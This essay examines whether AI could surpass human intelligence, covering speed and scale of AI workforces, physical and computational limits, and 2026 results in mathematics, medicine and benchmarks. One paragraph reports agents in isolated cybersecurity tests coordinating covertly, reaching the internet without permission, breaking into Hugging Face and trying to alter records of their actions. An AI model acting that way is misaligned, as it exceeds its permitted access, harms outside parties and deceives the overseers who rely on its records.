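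On the chips of a few years ago, a typical language model produced text at most a few dozen times faster than a fast typist, not ten million times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates that each token needed about 200 large matrix multiplications, done one after another at about 100 microseconds each. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, while a fast typist writes perhaps one word a second. One reader estimated that purpose-built chips could run such a model about a million times faster than a brain, but only with roughly 300,000 times the chip area of one leading processor. The author doubted even that, because signals would take too long to cross so much hardware.

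Hall estimates that even at 1,000 times human speed, a machine could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. But it would often have to wait for the rest of the world. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, a teacup that falls for half a second would seem to take over an hour to land.

### Millions of researchers

Numbers may matter more than speed. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a single company could run if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

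10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. An expert-level system might cost much more to run than today's models, which would reduce the number, but it would have to cost thousands of times more to bring it down to the size of the human workforce.

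Copying makes such a workforce easy to expand. A human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, and her children don't inherit her skills, whereas a copy of a program has all the original's skills as soon as it starts. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that regularly synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. They might also share a goal, and so avoid many of the conflicts that slow down human organisations. He notes that sharing memories requires a common format, which the first brain emulations would lack. Deutsch points out that the copies must also divide the available hardware among themselves.

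### Where coordination limits the gain

Twenty million researchers wouldn't make science 20 million times faster. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person who thought and acted ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Many problems are like this because each step depends on the result of the last.

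Communication also gets harder as a group grows. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 20 million form about 200 trillion. Organisations deal with this through managers, summaries and specialisation, all of which lose information.

Human science may already show diminishing returns from adding researchers. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances on four lists and estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. The reader attributed this to organisation, because scientists can read only a small part of what others publish. Another reader, who had worked on the material graphene, thought the problems themselves had become harder, since the first graphene experiments were simple and each new one was much harder than the last. Shared memory would help AIs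 doing research keep up with each other's findings, but it would not make the problems easier.

A million identical copies of a program may all make the same mistake, and a majority vote among them would not correct it. Hall observes that science often advances when a maverick rejects what everyone else believes. Individuals often start from the wrong assumptions, but a varied community can try many and eventually find some that fit. Developers could get some of this variety by training different models or giving copies different experiences, but this would make the systems harder to coordinate.

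### What a ceiling on quality would mean for danger

If AI could surpass human thinking only in speed, not in quality, people could in principle follow any of its plans, given enough time. That would remove one fear, that an AI might act on ideas no human could ever understand.

People might not have time to check everything an AI writes. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 160,000 tokens a day, so it would take over 60 million full-time readers to check everything OpenAI's computers could write. Other AI systems could do much of the checking, but people would then have to trust those systems.

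Deutsch thinks AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", but he calls it a fallacy to think faster hardware makes them uniquely dangerous, because the same technology will speed up human thought. His argument depends on human thought speeding up by the time AGIs do. A program can run on a new chip the day someone installs it, but nobody yet knows how to move a person's thinking onto one, so for now people can use the chip only as a tool.

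In 2007 Hall also gave two reasons not to be alarmed: only the top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and early ones would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Instead, AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

AI agents can cause trouble through numbers alone. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Human hackers do all of these things, so keeping AI from exceeding human quality would not have prevented the incident.

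An AI could also be dangerous while superhuman in only one field. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that being far superior on one or two dimensions may give an AI a decisive advantage, because human groups have often won with fairly small leads in technology or planning. Chan and colleagues expect that AI may be superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. They think this could give society more time to respond, but warn that attack and defence may not speed up equally. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

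## Limits of physics and prediction that bind every mind

Physics and mathematics limit what AI systems can compute and foresee, no matter how many run or how fast they think. The same limits apply to brains, so they don't show that AI must stay below the human level. But if brains were already close to these limits, they could stop AI just above that level.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

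In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy (roughly, its disorder) falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T* this takes an amount of heat

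E = kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit at body temperature, 310 kelvin, takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many arithmetical operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's tasks equally well. Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

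Estimates of how much computing a brain does depend partly on what counts as an operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the figure at about 10¹⁵ if only the signals that cross synapses count. Adding the processing inside each neuron's branches, and then slower chemical signals, raises it by orders of magnitude. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ for emulating a brain, depending on how much biological detail the emulation includes. The top figure is over 100 million times the number of bits a brain could erase, so it probably reflects the computing needed to simulate the brain's chemistry, not the amount of useful computing the brain does.

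Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum energy efficiency of conventional chips by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

| | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| AI chips in practice, 2026 | about 10¹² |
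| Brain, at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Best possible conventional chip | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer's limit at body temperature | about 3 × 10²⁰ (bits erased) |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because one arithmetic operation can erase many bits. But even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, the limit would be over 60 times the highest brain figure in the table.

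A machine also isn't limited to the brain's 20 watts. At today's efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre performs about 10²¹ operations a second, a million times Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain. If matching a brain took 10²¹, the data centre could match only one.

A rough calculation in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) suggests that the human brain is not close to physical limits, while Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* holds that it is. In one simple model, a neuron loses about one bit of information each time it fires. For 100 billion neurons firing once a second, Landauer's minimum power for that loss is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, and the brain uses nearly 70 billion times that.

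### Reversible computing, light and Lloyd's limit

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 loses some, because an output of 0 could come from three pairs of inputs. A circuit that outputs its inputs along with the answer loses nothing and can run backwards. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), known physics sets no minimum energy for such reversible computing. Ordinary chips don't work this way, and a reversible computer would have to run slowly to save much energy.

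The speed of light limits how large a fast computer can be. Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, a widely used AI chip. In a computer the size of the Earth, a signal could cross from one side to the other and back only about a dozen times a second. A planet-sized superintelligence therefore can't be fast as a single mind, though it could be a large community of fast minds.

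Quantum mechanics sets a far higher limit. A system with energy *E* can pass through at most 2E/πħ distinguishable states a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that converted all its mass into energy for computing, and calculated a maximum of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Such a computer would be hotter than the centre of the Sun, so nobody expects to build one. Lloyd's figure shows only that this limit is far above the human level.

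### Whether superintelligence would need too much energy

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy makes superintelligence very unlikely with present technology. They don't think it is impossible in principle. They estimate the power it would need as

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s.

E(brain) is the power the brain uses, which they put at 12 watts, and *f* is how much less efficient computers are than brains. *G* is the number of people the system has to outdo, and *s* is the required margin. They set *s* at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

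The result depends mostly on *f*, which Stiefel and Coggan estimate from the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulations of mouse brains. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours for each second of brain activity. Scaled up to a human brain, this comes to 2.7 gigawatts, which they multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran so slowly. They get an *f* of 2.7 × 10¹³, although their own inputs give about a quarter of that.

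The equation gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2% of the Sun's output, for a system that outdoes all eight billion people. It gives about 10¹⁵ watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, for a system that outdoes a single person.

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must do the same amount of computation. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But the amount of computation a task needs depends on the method. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. Nobody would estimate the energy needed for sorting by simulating the neurons of someone doing it. Sandberg was answering a similar argument by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had estimated that a computer with a human mind's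 abilities would need over 10 terawatts of power.

Present energy use is also far below what the equation suggests. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) draws on published estimates to put the energy used at 0.34 watt-hours for a short chatbot answer, 4.7 for an answer with extended reasoning, and 150 for a coding agent's task. A 20-watt brain uses 150 watt-hours in seven and a half hours. The coding figure is the least certain because it is based on one person's usage records, and it could be anywhere from 60 to 290.

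A blog post, *llms are as energy efficient as brains*, compares the energy a person's brain and an AI agent use on a professional task that takes a person 6.7 hours. The brain uses about 135 watt-hours, and the agent uses 50 to 500. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, simulating a brain for 6.7 hours would take about a trillion times as much energy as the agent's upper figure of 500 watt-hours.

They could reply that today's agents can't do everything a person can, and they explicitly don't count success in limited domains as evidence of human-level intelligence. But even if general intelligence needed a million times as much energy per task as these agents use, it would still need only a millionth of the energy the simulation implies. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) cite the equation again, this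 time to argue for more efficient hardware modelled on the brain.

Energy limits how much AI people can run. As of mid-2026, all the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, the agents would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all data centres were expected to use in 2026. A superintelligence would also need power stations and transmission lines to do anything large in the physical world, and however intelligent it was, it would have to wait for the concrete to set.

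### Problems that no mind can solve in every case

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result about halting to almost any question about what programs do. Suppose an AI could always tell whether a program would ever print 7. To find out whether some program halts, it could remove the program's printing instructions and add one at the end that prints 7. The altered program prints 7 exactly when the original halts, so the AI would have solved the halting problem.

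Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that such results rule out complete guarantees of security. The theorem rules out only a method that works for *every* program, so Raye goes too far in arguing that a superintelligence would have to simulate another to find out what it would do. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to a billion takes a billion steps, but anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can give its result without running it. Programmers can also write software so that its behaviour is easy to prove. A superintelligence might therefore be sure about a successor it had designed carefully, but not about every rival it met.

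NP-hard problems also limit every mind. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a number of towns. If P ≠ NP, no method can do this quickly in the worst cases, no matter who or what uses it. But a good trip is much easier to find than the best one. A computer can quickly find the shortest network of roads connecting all the towns. This network can't be longer than the shortest trip, because removing one leg from that trip leaves all the towns connected. Driving along each road in the network once in each direction visits every town, and taking shortcuts past towns already visited makes the drive no longer, so the result is at most twice the shortest length. In practice, programs do far better. For a test problem with 1.9 million places around the world, they have found a trip within 0.05% of the shortest possible, so even a perfect mind could improve on it by no more than that.

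If P ≠ NP, some hard problems are hard even to approximate. For example, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. This result concerns worst cases, so it has the same weakness as the argument that human behaviour is intractable to learn.

Cryptographers design problems that are hard in nearly every case. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Under Landauer's limit, an ordinary computer that erased just one bit for each key it tried would need more energy to try them all than the Sun gives off in 10²² years. A superintelligence couldn't break such a cipher by brute force, but like human spies, it could look for a flaw in the design or trick someone into revealing the key.

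### Chaos and foresight

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, an initial error of δ grows after *t* days to

δ × 2^(t/2).

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, or ten days. With measurements a thousand times better, the error would take about ten more doublings to get there, so the forecast would last about 20 days longer. A millionfold improvement would add about 40 days. Adding a year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times better. More intelligence can't supply that precision, and Raye notes that quantum uncertainty limits how precise measurements can be.

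The real atmosphere may be even less predictable. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by less than the one before.

Chaos limits people as much as it limits AI, and AI can still outperform them within that limit, as it has in forecasting hurricanes. But of the limits discussed here, chaos most undermines the popular idea of a superintelligence that foresees every move years in advance. Small events can alter the course of wars, markets and elections, and people change their behaviour in response to predictions. A superintelligence could estimate the odds better than anyone and still be unable to say who will win an election in ten years' time.

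Some facts are also missing from any amount of data. Past events may have left no trace, and existing records may fit more than one explanation. For instance, if people who sleep badly are more often depressed, poor sleep may cause depression, or the reverse. Raye points out that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all of humanity's data often could not tell such explanations apart, because that requires someone to intervene and see what changes.

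A superintelligence could often do without long-range forecasts by adjusting its plan as events unfolded. But it would then have to keep observing and acting until the plan was complete, which would give people more chances to notice and interfere.

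## What AI systems have done and how it bears on the claim

One success is enough to refute the claim that no AI could ever do a certain thing. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof" in this sense. A failure shows only that one system couldn't do something with one set of tools and instructions. Failures would start to suggest a limit if they continued for years while developers put far more data and computing power into overcoming them, so a weak result is most informative when compared with earlier systems' results.

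Successes have a limited reach too, since a triumph in one field doesn't refute a claim about the whole range of intellectual tasks.

### Proofs of open problems

The Riemann hypothesis, which Koellner used in 2018 as an example of a question nobody could answer, now has a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof came with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the next day that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. A claim to have found a fatal flaw spread widely online, but Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that experts still accept the proof. According to Defector's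 *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, the code has since shrunk to as little as 76,000 lines, and some leading mathematicians are starting to follow the argument.

Levent Alpöge says he set the direction for his work with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he proposed combining two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right counterpart of that setting for the full problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

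An older proof of a related result relies on the fact that a root of an equation can count several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated this with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. One of Claude's contributions was to suggest how long the chain should be. Their proof is therefore excellent evidence that a mathematician with AI can do what mathematicians alone had failed to do since 1859, but weaker evidence that the AI could have chosen the approach.

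Results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are more informative on that question. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, usually with a single prompt, and the model produced results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of each result very roughly between $100 and $1,000. It also reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried.

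The model solved six percent of these problems, none of which humans had solved. Some may have been open only because few people had tried them, but that is unlikely for the 90 that appear in an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. A month earlier, the same model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*.

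Not all of the October results had been checked by computer. Leech and colleagues say 42% came with a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times reports 127, about a third. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. OpenAI didn't say which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether the failures have anything in common.

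One of the October results was about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 2.25. In November the company proved that no method can have a lower exponent, so the true value is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

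The most systematic count is djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so it doesn't measure what AI can do unaided. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls this kind of list a crude metric because it is hard to value each contribution. But the previous record was four in a year, and no reasonable change to the ranking would eliminate the increase.

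### Diagnosis and long tasks

Medicine is a useful contrast because a diagnosis doesn't follow from axioms. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested its MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians on more typical emergency cases.

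Simulated patients answer every question, but real ones may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it. The study also didn't test specialists, who usually handle hard cases. Still, a sick body has most of Landgrebe and Smith's seven marks of a complex system, and MAI-DxO outperformed these doctors without a complete model of the body.

Mathematics and diagnosis both involve well-defined questions. METR, the organisation that assessed Anthropic's research, measures AI more broadly, by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. If a model finishes nearly all the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and fails most of those that take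 a day, its horizon is about two hours, however long the model itself takes.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software, and a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with three days of work unsupervised.

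### What benchmark scores measure

Landgrebe and Smith distrust any inference from test scores to general ability. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 software problems taken from real open-source projects. A model has to change a project's code, and the project's own tests determine whether the change works. Leading models scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of problems that people had vetted. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and had found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which strongly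 suggests that the solutions were in the training data.

Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while bad tests lower it by rejecting correct solutions. The auditors chose problems that a model kept failing, so 59.4% is not the share of flawed problems in the whole set. The audit shows that the score was unreliable, but doesn't by itself show that the models were worse programmers than the score suggested.

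A later test, SWE-bench Pro, used some code that was not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith note that the new tasks were deliberately longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only part of the drop.

Testers also found that commercial models could guess the wording of a wrong answer that had been hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare anonymous answers from two models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. This inflates scores even when nobody cheats. If ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by ten points, the highest score will be about 15 points above the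 versions' true level on average.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the audits weaken the empirical case for general intelligence in machines but are no evidence that it is impossible. This is fair, because contamination is a serious problem for tests whose answers are already written down, but it can't explain a correct answer to a question nobody had answered before.

### Problems with no answer to memorise

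Landgrebe and Smith expect that machines would fail if testers kept their material out of the training data, renewed it continually and protected it against optimisation. They argue that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". As evidence they cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study of how reasoning models perform as problems become more complex. The models in that study are now more than a year old.

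Unsolved mathematical problems meet these conditions about as well as any test could. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, new problems keep appearing, and confident prose doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof. Taken literally, the prediction is false. Landgrebe and Smith's paper is dated 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released its results and six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

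A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website launched on 26 November where volunteers point their AI agents at open problems. Some agents produced valid proofs of statements that someone had translated incorrectly into Lean. Many of the site's other solutions concern obscure number sequences. The mistranslations are a good reason to distrust the total of 2,616 solved problems, but they don't affect the Riemann proof, because its certification covered the statement as well as the steps.

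Landgrebe and Smith could retreat to a weaker version of their claim, that the proofs are new but everything in them is old. A comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gives this some support. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another that comes from ergodic theory. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". But he also called the solutions "deeply creative", and repeated the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks each and apply them again and again. If reusing a trick in an unexpected place doesn't count as coping with new material, then much of human mathematics doesn't count either.

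*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) develops the weaker version into a proper argument. Some advances need a new kind of object, not just a new arrangement of known ones. Évariste Galois explained why some fifth-degree equations can be solved in terms of roots and others can't by attaching a group of permutations to each equation, which began a new branch of mathematics. Turing had to see that a clerk following a rulebook could be defined mathematically. A program that searches for the best example of an already named kind of object will never introduce a new kind, however long it runs. Gangloff says that if current AI models only recombine and search, such advances are out of their reach in principle.

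Gangloff presents that "if" as an open question and infers an answer from the fact that AI's best-known discoveries had mostly been examples and constructions, such as a better arrangement of spheres. That pattern didn't last. Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%) were counterexamples, and djbinder finds that counterexamples make up a slightly smaller share of AI's results on prominent problems than of people's. Gangloff's main point holds without this evidence, however, because proving that something is true in every case is still far from inventing group theory.

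Gangloff's argument still does not support a ceiling at the human level. Very few mathematicians have founded a branch of mathematics, so a machine that could do everything else would be ahead of nearly all of them. Gangloff also limits the claim to current designs. He is fairly optimistic that a system that could experiment on simulated physical processes might learn to import new concepts from science, as mathematicians did with entropy.

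### Whether mathematics is a special case

The most natural defence of Landgrebe and Smith's position is that mathematics is a closed world, where the rules never change and a computer can check every answer. Success there may therefore be little evidence that AI could look after a toddler. Defector makes a similar distinction between fields that rest on deduction, where AI has advanced fastest, and fields such as physics, where experiments are needed to choose between theories that all make sense on paper. One OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

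No human has produced an accepted theory of quantum gravity either, so that failure doesn't separate machines from people. Calling mathematics "closed" can also make it sound easier than it is. The rules of proof are fixed, but they allow so many possible steps that no computer could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by trying them all, so finding one requires judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

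But defenders of the claim are right that mathematics gives reinforcement learning an unusual amount of feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

### Work without a quick check

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They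 also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by grading their own work.

The 17-point gap between two models with nearly the same benchmark index supports Landgrebe and Smith's complaint that such scores miss something. But the standard was demanding, because a specialised research group was judging its own kind of work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

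METR's update of November 2026 also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The gap also appears inside AI companies. Naam compares benchmark-based estimates of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with what the companies observe. The observed length is about nine minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, or six hours or more. Part of the difference comes from how people measure the length of a task, since an expert who knows a company's code may need only a tenth of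 the time a generally skilled programmer would. Even if that accounted for a factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap would remain.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

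A gap can widen even while both sides improve, if one improves faster, and there is some evidence that this is happening. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests of AI, whereas the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on its own research tasks between March and October. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. When experts have to grade every answer by hand, they can't grade many, and they may disagree.

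### What the arguments led one to expect

One argument for a ceiling is that a system that learns from people can at best equal them. This argument implies a clearer and riskier prediction than some of the others, and the prediction has failed in mathematics. No one had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to imitate. The exponent of matrix multiplication is an even better example, because a model that only repeated the prevailing expert opinion would have answered 2.

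The argument from complex systems has a mixed record. Landgrebe and Smith's general claims about learned models suggested that machines would do poorly at forecasting hurricanes, diagnosing hard cases and working in unfamiliar kitchens, but machines have done well at all three. The weak results on open-ended work fit their view much better, though they also fit the simpler explanation that AI improves most slowly where feedback is scarce. If scarce feedback is the obstacle, AI should catch up on open-ended work as developers find ways to score it, but if Landgrebe and Smith are right, better scoring won't help. One year of data on a few tasks can't settle this, though the improvement METR found in test design counts slightly against their view.

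Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that any AI built in the next few decades would be a decoy that sufficiently critical testing would expose as unlike a person. Epoch AI's graders did find the kind of faults a critical tester would look for. But a system can be unlike people and also better than they are, and finding proofs that have eluded every mathematician is one way to be both.

Lucas's argument implied no prediction that the new proofs could test. Penrose's view of mathematical understanding suggested that computers would do badly at finding deep proofs, but the 2026 results show otherwise.

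The remaining arguments concern how AI develops. Diminishing returns are not yet visible in time horizons on checkable tasks, which are still doubling every few months, but spending on AI has also risen steeply and may be hiding them. Salib expected capable systems to be reluctant to improve AI, yet today's models write most of the code at the leading AI companies. This is not yet a fair test of his argument, because the argument applies to systems that can improve themselves on their own, and Epoch AI's test of invention suggests that the models of October 2026 could not.
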